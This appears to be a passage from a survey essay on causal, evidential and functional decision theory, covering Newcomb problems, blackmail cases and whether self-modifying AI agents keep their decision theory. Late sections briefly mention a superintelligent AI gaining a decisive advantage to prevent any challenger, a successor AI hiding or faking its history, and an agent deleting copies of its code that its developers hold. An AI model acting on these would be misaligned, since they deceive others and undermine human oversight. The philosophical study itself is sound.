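He illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because whichever prediction she hears, that bet has the better payoff. She loses $0.70 per bet on average, while a CDT agent backs the Yankees and gains $0.70. Ahmed replies that the EDT agent makes the choice with the better expected return given the prediction. Schwarz objects that measuring success by expected return given the agent's information already assumes EDT.

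Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the disagreement by treating a decision problem as an experiment and asking what we vary. If we vary only the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always produces $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond, agents whose theories recommend taking one box get more money. Someone deciding what kind of agent to build would want the results of the second experiment, but those results do not necessarily show which act is rational for the agent once it is built. In August 2026, Neal defended two-boxing with versions of the problem that someone could stage, in which the predictor relies on statistical patterns.

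### Objections to FDT

FDT agents refuse both the Adversarial Offer and the demand for $100 million, but Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that they make terrible choices in other cases. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people asks for a single payment of $1. You know you will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent may refuse to pay, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the demand has already arrived and refusing can't prevent it.

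A defender of FDT replied in the comments that an FDT agent does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat to cause $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. This is less than the $1,000 demanded, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. For a demand of $1, the threshold is one mistake in a million.

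The reply makes Schwarz's case much rarer, but he points out that it is still possible. An FDT agent will lose $1,000,000 to save $1 in the very few cases where the blackmailer misjudges her. Another defender suggested that anyone about to refuse should suspect that she exists only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

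In Schwarz's second example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so Schwarz thinks FDT tells him to have them and be miserable. A CDT agent in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

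One defender of FDT objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same as the son's, because the father's own existence did not depend on whether he had a child. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that it was. He still thought he was right about what FDT recommends, but was willing to be corrected if someone showed him how to apply the theory properly. Another defender said that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent's options are better. Causal decision theorists use the same argument to defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a supporter of FDT who uses it here has to explain why it fails there.

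A third objection concerns FDT's main open problem, which is how to reason from the false assumption that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions when, for example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction. But anything follows logically from a mathematical falsehood, so an FDT agent who reasoned this way about Newcomb's problem could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars. Schwarz wonders why she does not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

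Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, since fewer people blackmail them. But he thinks an engineer could get most of this benefit by changing an agent's goals. A vengeful CDT agent would rather suffer than let a blackmailer profit, so blackmailers would leave it alone. The commenter who had raised the point about mistakes objected that this proposal abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The proposal also would not help a CDT agent that cares only about paperclips. Still, it suggests that a powerful CDT agent with suitable goals could be hard to exploit.

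### A losing problem for any theory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every situation, since a mind reader could always give a million dollars to the followers of some other theory. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this definition can be understood in several ways. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

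Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that even a restriction to fair problems may not be enough. Take any decision theory X. An agent can take one of two boxes but not both. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $2,000 if X does not permit taking it, and is empty if X does. The agent knows all this. There are three possibilities:

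- X permits only the transparent box. The opaque box then contains $2,000, and followers of X get $1,000. Followers of another theory, Y, could take the opaque box and get $2,000.
- X permits only the opaque box. It is then empty, and followers of X get nothing. Followers of Y could take the transparent box and get $1,000.
- X permits either box, or a random choice between them. The opaque box is again empty. Followers of Y who always take the transparent box get $1,000, while followers of X may get nothing.

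In the third case, a follower of X may take the transparent box and do as well as anyone, but X also permits her to take the empty box. If we revise X to require the transparent box here, the revised theory loses in another problem, where the opaque box is filled according to the revised theory's recommendation. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which excludes the form of CDT that allows only ratifiable choices.

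It also doesn't help to say that a theory's recommendations depend on the agent's prior, the probabilities she starts with. We can choose a prior and fill the opaque box if X does not permit agents with that prior to take it. An X agent with a different prior may do well in this problem, but we can construct a similar one for her prior.

Whoever sets up the boxes only has to work out what X permits, not predict what the agent will do, and that should be possible if agents can follow X at all. The boxes have the same contents whatever theory an agent follows, so a defender of X cannot say, as causal decision theorists say about Newcomb's problem, that the richer agents had better options.

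One of the three responses Skalse considers is that the problem is unfair, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes it. The agent can get the larger prize, and her payoff depends on which box she takes, not directly on which theory she follows. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game in which anyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent is punished. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. For Skalse's boxes, this would mean comparing how each theory's followers do in the problem built against that theory. Followers of every theory that recommends the transparent box there would earn $1,000, so those theories would tie. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to find the matching problem in general.

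Another response is that followers of X and Y do not really face the same problem. They see the same boxes and have the same options, but if they know which theory they follow, they expect different results from each choice. Skalse thinks this response could work, but it would also rule out comparing agents in Newcomb's problem who can predict their own choices.

Finally, one can argue that X's followers are right to take the transparent box even though they get less, because if X recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty and they would get nothing. But followers of Y do not seem to be making a mistake when they take the $2,000. The right choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

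### Asking for less than the best result

Unless one of these responses works, no theory can meet the standard of never being outperformed, so the standard cannot identify one theory that all highly intelligent agents would follow. An argument against a particular theory then needs a weaker standard that at least one other theory can meet.

Wells discusses a principle on which a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory can avoid it without letting the agent bind herself in advance. Skalse's problem still does not meet this condition, because some other theory always avoids the shortfall there. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a causal decision theorist concludes that the sign of rational choice is creating wealth over the long run, rather than having it. Supporters of one-boxing are unlikely to accept this standard as neutral, since a million dollars already in the box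 presumably does not count as wealth the agent created.

A more promising standard is that an agent should never accept an avoidable loss, where a loss means ending up with less than she started with. A follower of X who takes the transparent box meets this standard, because although she knowingly leaves $1,000 behind, she still has $1,000 more than she started with. An EDT agent who pays the researcher $100 million violates it, because she would have kept that money by refusing, whether or not there was a scandal. So does a CDT agent who pays $0.20 to avoid the Adversarial Offer, because she could have kept the money by refusing everything.

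Whether FDT's loss is avoidable depends on when we ask. Once the blackmailer has demanded $1, paying would avoid a much larger loss. Before the demand, a policy of refusing costs less. So the standard has to specify whether a loss must be avoidable from the agent's current position or from some earlier viewpoint, and supporters of CDT and FDT will disagree about which to use.

Even with that settled, we could not use the standard to select one theory. An agent that refused every trade would never lose to a dealer, however badly it did at everything else. Avoiding losses can therefore be at most one requirement on a capable agent, which must also be able to gain something when it has the chance.

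## What a self-modifying agent would turn itself into

An agent that expects to lose money to a predictor can try to avoid her, or it can change how it makes decisions before she makes her prediction. People change how they will choose imperfectly, through promises and contracts, but a program that can edit its own code could do it exactly. CDT and EDT are not always reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that starts with either theory will sometimes replace it if it can, though CDT and EDT agents will not adopt the same replacement.

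### Two predictors and one chance to rewrite

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains the change with a timeline, which we can turn into a full example. At 6am, a predictor scans an agent's code. At 7am, the agent gains the power to rewrite its code, and at 8am a second predictor scans the code. At 9am, the agent faces two Newcomb's problems with the usual prizes, one set up by each predictor. Both predictors are right 99% of the time, and the 6am predictor takes into account that the agent may rewrite itself.

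At 7am, a CDT agent considers what each possible rewrite of its code would cause. The 8am predictor will read whatever code it installs, so a rule of taking one box from her is worth $990,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000. The agent installs one-boxing for her. Nothing it does at 7am can affect the 6am predictor's scan, so a rule of taking both boxes from her is worth $1,000 more than a rule of taking one, whatever she predicts. The agent installs two-boxing for the 6am predictor, although it knows that she has almost certainly foreseen this and will leave the box empty.

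This new rule is called Son-of-CDT. According to Arbital, it works roughly like FDT for correlations that arise after 7am and like CDT for older ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent would cooperate with a copy made after 7am but defect against one made earlier, even if the older copy had rewritten itself in the same way.

On average, an agent that stayed with CDT would get $22,000 from the two problems, Son-of-CDT would get $1,001,000, and an agent that took one box from both predictors would get $1,980,000.

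An agent that can write any rule it likes will include an exception for the 6am predictor, because it expects to earn $1,000 more that way than by simply adopting FDT. If it had to choose between keeping CDT and adopting FDT, it would adopt FDT, which it values $978,000 more highly. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) considers a choice of this kind and argues that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a follower of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, on a large class of problems.

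The new rule also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. At 5am, a CDT agent would have installed one-boxing against both predictors, and at 8:30am it would install two-boxing against both. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), describes a CDT agent as gradually ceasing to care about whatever lies outside its causal future. Rewriting itself stops this process but doesn't reverse it. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents that the new agent builds will inherit the same cut-off, so they too will treat a predictor differently if her knowledge of them dates from before 7am.

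A CDT agent that cannot edit its code can still commit itself by cruder methods. In an example from Arbital, the agent pays an assistant $100 to stand nearby with a gun and threaten to shoot if the agent takes the extra $1,000. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away.

The agent has a reason to rewrite itself only if it thinks it might face such problems, but even a small chance can be enough. With these prizes, a rewrite that costs $1 is worthwhile if the chance of meeting the 8am predictor is above about one in a million. Arbital reports the view that no sufficiently advanced AI would use an unstable theory "for longer than 500 milliseconds". This view assumes the AI can edit itself freely and understands what the edits would do.

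### Why an EDT agent would also bind itself

An EDT agent at 7am treats its choice of rule as evidence about both scans. If it installs one-boxing, both predictors probably expected one-boxing, so it wants to one-box in both problems. It would do that at 9am anyway, so these two problems give it no reason to change, but it would have a reason if the boxes were transparent.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Arbital attributes to Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to take B alone on seeing it full. Once an EDT agent sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that B is empty. The agent would just conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, so it takes both boxes to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so EDT agents rarely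 see the million and usually leave with $1,000, as CDT agents do.

At 7am, before the agent has seen the boxes, the evidence favors the opposite choice. Installing a rule to take only box B when it is full is evidence that the box will be full, so installing the rule is worth about $990,000, while leaving EDT in place is worth about $11,000. The agent therefore installs the rule and applies it to both predictors.

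The table shows what each rule does at 9am. In the transparent cases, it shows what the agent does on seeing the million.

| Rule | Opaque, 6am scan | Opaque, 8am scan | Transparent, 6am scan | Transparent, 8am scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| What CDT installs at 7am | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| EDT | One box | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
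| What EDT installs at 7am | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| FDT | One box | One box | One box | One box |

The same difficulty arises in a more natural case, Parfit's hitchhiker, where Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. You are dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take you to town if you pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, you already know you were rescued, so paying can neither cause the rescue nor give you evidence of it. CDT and EDT agents would therefore keep the money, and because the driver can tell, he leaves them behind. Carlsmith says he would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay. He then asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just learn to keep commitments.

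CDT and EDT agents can sometimes avoid this problem if they suspect they are in the predictor's simulation, where taking one box would cause her to fill the real box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that even a small probability of being simulated is enough, because the million is a thousand times the other prize. If the predictor runs two simulations, that probability might be two thirds. However, Carlsmith points out that this reasoning works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. It also doesn't help against a driver who reads faces rather than running a simulation.

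The rule that an EDT agent installs also has a cut-off, but it depends on what the agent knows rather than on what it can cause. An example is counterfactual mugging, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss in *Understanding Trust*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, provided that you would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, but once you know that the coin landed heads, paying only loses you $10.

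Suppose the predictor will toss the coin at 8am. At 7am, an EDT agent will modify itself to pay. A CDT agent will do the same if the predictor's forecast depends on the modified code, but not if the forecast is based on a scan taken at 6am. If the coin was instead tossed at 6:30am and the agent saw it land heads, neither an EDT nor a CDT agent will make the change. An FDT agent pays in all of these cases because it is updateless.

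### Blackmail that survives the rewrite

An agent that misses one predictor's million but can collect the next has only a modest weakness. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the same weakness would let someone extort money from a CDT agent even after it had rewritten itself.

The first example is an ordinary case of blackmail. A researcher can predict the behaviour of a rich AI from its source code. He has a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay after the release, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher knows this, so he releases the virus. But if the agent can rewrite itself before he obtains its code, it will make itself refuse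 to pay, and he will not release the virus.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. If the agent were going to rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, he could predict that from the original code and would not release the virus.

However, a CDT agent will not install the rule. The researcher is studying an earlier version of its code, so it reasons that nothing it does now can change his conclusion. If he has concluded that it will refuse, he won't release the virus, and the rule is unnecessary. If he has concluded that it will pay, he will release the virus, and the rule will turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. The agent therefore leaves itself open to blackmail, and the researcher foresees this and collects the money.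 If the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from installing the rule.

Being able to rewrite itself before the theft would not help the agent if the researcher is going to steal the original version of its code. Choosing whole policies doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein find that a version of CDT that does this refuses to pay in the ordinary case but still pays in the retro case.

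An EDT agent would install the rule of refusing. The agent cannot affect the researcher's forecast, but installing the rule is strong evidence that he expects the agent to refuse. (It would also bind itself to refuse the demand for $100 million that exploits its interest in good news about a scandal.) An FDT agent would refuse without installing anything.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we can't rely on an intelligent system to repair its own decision theory. It will fix only what counts as a fault under its present theory. A CDT agent does not count its vulnerability to retro blackmail as a fault, because it calculates that the repair would only make things worse.

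This is a good argument that the starting theory matters, but the attack works only if the researcher has the original code and can work out from it what the agent will turn itself into, which could be much harder than predicting a single choice. A CDT agent also has a causal reason to guard or delete old copies of its code, since a blackmailer without a copy cannot use one to predict the agent. That defence fails against someone who already has a copy, such as the agent's developers.

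### Yudkowsky and Cohen on the inherited weakness

In a 2018 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen disagreed about how much this weakness would matter. Cohen thought there was a more than 99% chance of a good outcome for humanity if we built a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals. He accepted that the agent would soon stop following CDT, but he saw no reason to distrust the successor it chose if he trusted the original.

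Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT agent offered one cent accepts, since one cent is better than nothing. A CDT agent making the offer gives away almost everything if it knows that the other player will refuse anything less. Yudkowsky argued that a follower of logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, could exploit this by predictably refusing any offer below $9.99.

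Cohen asked why a CDT agent that was free to modify itself could not become unexploitable before any such rival appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the rival would ignore the attempt and demand $9.99 from the successor too, because it would already have worked out what kind of successor a CDT agent builds. The CDT agent sees no way for its choice of successor to affect the demand, so it builds one that gives in. On this view, exploitability is a stable property that the agent's descendants inherit.

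The argument resembles retro blackmail, but it is less clear here what the rival is responding to. Cohen doubted that a rival could say which agents count as successors of a CDT agent. The successors cannot be all agents that come into existence after a CDT agent, since at least one human has presumably followed CDT already. He asked whether an FDT agent would also receive only one cent if the person who built it had an ancestor who followed CDT.

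Yudkowsky said that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that all CDT agents should tend to build. Cohen replied that it could be almost any algorithm, because a CDT agent would choose its successor based on the opponents it expected. If these opponents treated some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. If they treated no later agent fairly, starting with a different decision theory would not help.

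Cohen seems to be right about rivals who judge an agent by its present code. A CDT agent at 7am can change the code that such a rival will examine at 8am, so it has good reason to install code that refuses unfair offers. A rival can exploit the rewritten agent only if the rival's demand depends on something settled before the rewrite, such as an old copy of the code or a record of where the agent came from.

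In another discussion of the exchange, someone later suggested that because the rival has to know the successor's history, the successor could hide that history, pretend that it had always followed something like FDT, or leave the rival uncertain. Whether this would work depends on what records survive and how good each side is at deception and detection. If both are superintelligent, the rival might be as good at reconstructing the successor's past as the successor is at hiding it.

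Cohen's other reply was that an unbounded AI that came first would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anything able to challenge it from ever being built. In that case the AI would still have the weakness, but no opponent would exist to exploit it. Cohen added that an outcome would count as a success only if the AI could prevent challengers in this way, and that once it could, a better decision theory would bring no further benefit.

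Yudkowsky also thought that developers might be able to use CDT safely in their first advanced AI if it had a limited task, considered only nearby and fairly probable matters, was not superintelligent across all domains, and could not freely modify itself.

How FDT agents would bargain with one another is also unsettled. Two agents dividing $10 would both get nothing if each always demanded $9.99. Arbital suggests that an agent who considers $5 fair should accept lower offers only some of the time. It might accept $4 with a probability of 83%, so that a proposer who tried to keep $6 would average slightly less than the $5 they would get from an even split. Arbital describes this as an informal proposal that nobody has derived from basic principles.

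### Whether an FDT agent would keep FDT

According to Arbital, agents who follow logical decision theory want to go on following it and don't need to bind themselves. This is true in the 7am example, where an FDT agent will take one box in all four cases anyway and so has nothing to gain from rewriting itself.

Demski and colleagues prove what they believe are the first published stability theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. In their model, an agent has a policy, which is a list of what it will do after each possible observation. Some of the agent's actions rewrite later parts of the list.

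If an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once may leave it indifferent to rewriting itself, but it will never strictly prefer to. The proof is that for any policy that involves rewriting, there is another that looks the same from outside but rewrites nothing. If the first has a robot change its circuits with a soldering iron, the second has the robot pretend to do so, then act as the altered robot would have acted. The two policies do equally well, so no policy that involves rewriting can be better than every policy that does not.

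Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. Powerful agents could not realistically plan every response in advance.

An earlier version of UDT, which chooses each response separately, is not always stable. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, then loses its memory of that choice and chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self probably pressed red, it will press red too. Such an agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself into one that chooses whole policies.

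Demski and colleagues prove that this version is stable if the agent does not face such coordination problems and several other conditions hold. One is that each rewrite changes only a single response. Another is that the agent can judge how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

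The same argument would apply to a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, if it assigned equal value to policies with the same outward behaviour. But nobody has fully specified how FDT evaluates its hypotheticals, so we cannot check this in general.

Another problem is that an updateless agent chooses from an earlier viewpoint, which may have been a bad one. An agent with limited time to think starts with beliefs that are close to arbitrary, because it has not yet worked out what follows from what it knows. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about people. Someone who now rejects the religion she grew up in would not want to follow the policies she would have chosen as a child. It is also unclear which facts an updateless agent should pretend not to know.

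Demski and colleagues hope to design an agent that learns from evidence in the normal way unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, an updateless agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the ones it saw and pays. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to get similar behaviour from an agent that is still working out the consequences of its own beliefs.

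### What a wish to change shows about a theory

CDT could tell its followers to abandon it without being mistaken, because an agent can have a good reason to change itself into almost anything if someone will reward it for doing so. In Carlsmith's example, a superintelligence offers you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio. You might sensibly take a pill that gave you this belief, but Paris would still be in France. Causal decision theorists can likewise argue that offering a million dollars to people who take one box gives you a reason to become such a person, but doesn't make taking one box rational.

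FDT agents would also switch to CDT if someone promised a large enough reward to every agent that did so. The stability theorems therefore have to assume that rewards depend only on behaviour. Demski and colleagues note that without this assumption, the environment could punish agents for staying as they are, or for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Defenders of FDT reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards agents only for their behaviour. She would fill the box even for an agent that took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet, and an agent doesn't have to believe anything false to get the money.

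Joyce's answer relies on the claim that one-boxers are offered better options. He imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000 but wishes she were the type of person who refuses it. She can want the options such people get without thinking they choose well. Arbital replies that Rachel is deciding what type of person she is when she chooses, so she is wrong to treat her type as something she can no longer control.

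A CDT agent's wish to bind herself is informative because she doesn't have it in every problem where EDT seems to disagree with CDT. Yudkowsky compares Newcomb's problem with a medical case in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is still bad news, since most people who chew have the gene. A CDT agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to taking one box from a predictor who had not yet scanned her, since the predictor will respond to what she is going to do. She would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since that wouldn't affect whether she has the gene.

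So the wish to change shows only that being disposed to take one box is useful, which causal decision theorists already accept. Carlsmith suspects the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "rational", since both sides agree about which dispositions, commitments and rewrites would leave the agent better off.

Stability doesn't prove that a decision theory is correct either. Son-of-CDT is stable because it judges any rewrite by what the original agent could have caused at 7am, and by that standard it is already the best rule. But it still pays the retro blackmailer. Arbital also concedes that alphabetical decision theory is stable. If a CDT agent expected large enough rewards for choosing alphabetically, it would install that rule. It would then never switch back to CDT, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal".

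## Which theories pass all the tests

Reflective stability is a weak recommendation by itself, since even alphabetical decision theory has it. Fewer theories pass all three tests. The table shows how nine kinds of agent do. "Simple trades" are trades in which nobody predicts the agent's choices. The first three rows describe preferences, which an agent could combine with any of several decision theories. The other rows assume preferences that satisfy the four axioms of expected utility.

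| Kind of agent | Sure loss to simple trades | Loss to predictors | Wish to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | Yes, unless it keeps to a plan | Depends on its decision theory | Unclear |
| Incomplete preferences | Disputed | Depends on its decision theory | Depends on its decision theory |
| Ambiguity aversion | Yes if its preferences are complete, otherwise disputed | Depends on its decision theory | Yes if its preferences are complete, otherwise disputed |
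| Orthodox CDT | No | Yes | Yes |
| CDT that requires a stable choice | No | Yes in Gallow's cycle, disputed in the Adversarial Offer | Yes |
| Son-of-CDT | No | Yes if they rely on its original code, otherwise disputed | No |
| EDT | No | Yes | Yes |
| EDT's chosen successor | No | Disputed | No |
| FDT or another updateless theory | No | Disputed | No if it chooses whole policies, but unproved for FDT |

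An agent with cyclic preferences that foresees a money pump would gladly bind itself to refuse the trades, but it may dislike every set of preferences that could replace its own. An ambiguity-averse agent will pay a cent to avoid getting an offer it knows it would accept, so it would rather rewrite itself to refuse the offer for free.

The entry for FDT's losses to predictors is disputed because philosophers disagree about whether to judge a refusal from before or after the blackmailer's demand. EDT's chosen successor would refuse the same demands, so its entry is also disputed.

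Causal decision theorists may also question whether wanting to rewrite oneself is a failure. Schwarz describes committing yourself to one box before the prediction as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. On this description, CDT could still be the right way to decide for anyone who has a decision to make. But a CDT agent that turned itself into such an automaton would still have stopped using CDT.

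The row for CDT with a stable choice covers several theories, including one that James Joyce defends. Joyce requires an agent to act only on beliefs that reflect all the free and relevant evidence, including evidence from her own deliberation. An agent facing a predictor therefore keeps revising her probabilities as she leans towards one choice or another. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences turns this theory into FDT. If so, Joyce's theory is unstable under changes that a causal theory should ignore, and is already partly a version of FDT.

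### How many theories survive

No row has an unqualified "no" in every column. If we judge losses from before the prediction, EDT's successor and at least some updateless theories pass. If we judge them from the moment of choice, as Schwarz does in the case of blackmail, none of the theories in the table passes.

How many theories pass also depends on the environment. Where nobody can predict or copy the agent, CDT, EDT and FDT all pass. If predictors exist but have no information about the agent from before it rewrote itself, Son-of-CDT has a good chance of passing as well. If someone pays agents to abandon whatever theory they follow, no theory is stable.

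We also have to decide whether to count theories by their formulas or by how their followers behave. CDT, EDT and FDT have different formulas but lead to the same behaviour when there are no predictors or copies. Similarly, the rule that an EDT agent installs at 7am gives the same choices as FDT in all four of the 9am problems.

FDT and EDT's successor do differ in other cases. In counterfactual mugging, if the agent saw the coin land heads before 7am, an FDT agent still pays, but EDT's successor does not. They also differ in the case of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An FDT agent would pet the kitten, because whether she is infected doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure. An EDT agent would not give its successor a rule to pet kittens, because installing that rule would be evidence of infection.

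Differences between theories can also be hard to tell apart from differences between goals. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a CDT agent defects if she cares only about her own money. If she cares equally about her copy's money, she cooperates, because cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives the copy an extra $1,000,000 whatever the copy does. An observer might mistake her for an FDT agent. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because otherwise there is no copy for her to care about.

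In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that arguments from guaranteed losses establish that an agent should behave as if it had some set of probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility. These arguments don't establish that the agent must calculate that way, or which probabilities it should have.

For example, suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is somewhere between 30% and 70% and won't be more precise. Today she can accept a bet that wins $11 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Tomorrow she can accept a bet that wins $11 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Each bet is worth between −$3.70 and $4.70 on average, depending on which probability she uses, so she could reasonably refuse either. But if she refuses both, she misses a guaranteed $1.

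Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule Clifton and DiGiovanni describe, she compares whole plans. She may pick any plan that no other plan beats at every probability in her range. She rejects "refuse both" because "accept both" is better whatever the chance of rain. She therefore avoids the sure shortfall without settling on one probability.

The discussion under *Winning isn't enough* adds that she has to keep excluding plans she could have rejected from her earlier viewpoint. If she refuses today's bet and then starts her reasoning afresh tomorrow, refusing the second bet will seem acceptable again. Her rule therefore requires her to stick to an earlier viewpoint to some degree, as updateless agents do.

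### What updateless agents can still disagree about

Even if only updateless agents pass, they can differ in their priors. Suppose Ann and Ben are both updateless, and each faces counterfactual mugging with the same $10 and $100 as before, but with a coin that may not be fair. Ann starts with a 50% probability of heads, and Ben starts with 95%. They value a policy of paying as follows:

Ann: 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

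Ben: 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50

The coin lands heads, so Ann hands over $10 and Ben keeps his money. Neither wants to rewrite themselves, and neither has accepted a sure loss, because Ann would have received $100 if the coin had landed tails, and Ben's policy cannot cost him anything.

A bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit by dealing with both Ann and Ben. He could buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads from Ann for $0.60 and sell it to Ben for $0.90, keeping $0.30 however the coin lands. But this profit depends on their disagreement, and he could not guarantee himself one from either of them alone.

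Priors matter more to updateless agents than to other agents. If Ann and Ben updated in the usual way, both would be certain of heads after seeing the coin, and both would refuse to pay. As updateless agents, they agree on how the coin landed but act differently, because each follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

Updateless agents can also differ in when their commitments begin. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents have strong incentives to become updateless as early as possible, because an agent that waits may learn of other agents' commitments and give in to them. But becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and real agents haven't worked out all the consequences, so they have to decide how long to think before committing.

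Suppose two agents must divide $10, and each can either commit immediately to demanding $9 or think first. If only one commits, she gets $9 and the other accepts $1. If both think first, they get $5 each. If both commit, they get nothing. When an agent believes that the other will commit with probability q, committing is worth 9(1 − q) dollars on average and thinking first is worth q + 5(1 − q). Committing is better when q is below 80%. If both agents estimate q at 50%, both commit and get nothing, even though each chose the option with the higher expected payoff given her estimate.

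Oesterheld argues in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* that an agent should commit to cooperating before it learns how many others cooperate, so that others make similar commitments. An AI would probably understand this reasoning before it knew enough about evolved minds to estimate how many of them cooperate.

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for reducing the danger of committing too early. It lets an agent revise its commitments when it discovers possibilities it had overlooked. For example, two drivers are heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One commits to driving straight because it has never occurred to her that some drivers never swerve. When she thinks of this, the proposal lets her swerve if she would have planned to do so had she known about such drivers from the start. The proposal still requires a choice of starting point,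 because the agent needs a prior for the possibilities it discovers.

Finally, updateless agents can disagree about what depends on their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation FDT relies on "subjunctive dependence", and it clearly holds between two working calculators. It is harder to judge between agents that are similar but not copies. Suppose two companies build agents that make the same choice 90% of the time, and these agents face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000.

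An updateless EDT agent treats its policy as evidence of the other agent's. It values cooperating at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and defecting at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so it cooperates. An updateless CDT agent defects if its policy has no causal influence on the other agent's. An FDT agent's choice depends on whether the two programs count as running the same decision procedure, and FDT has no exact rule for programs that only nearly match.

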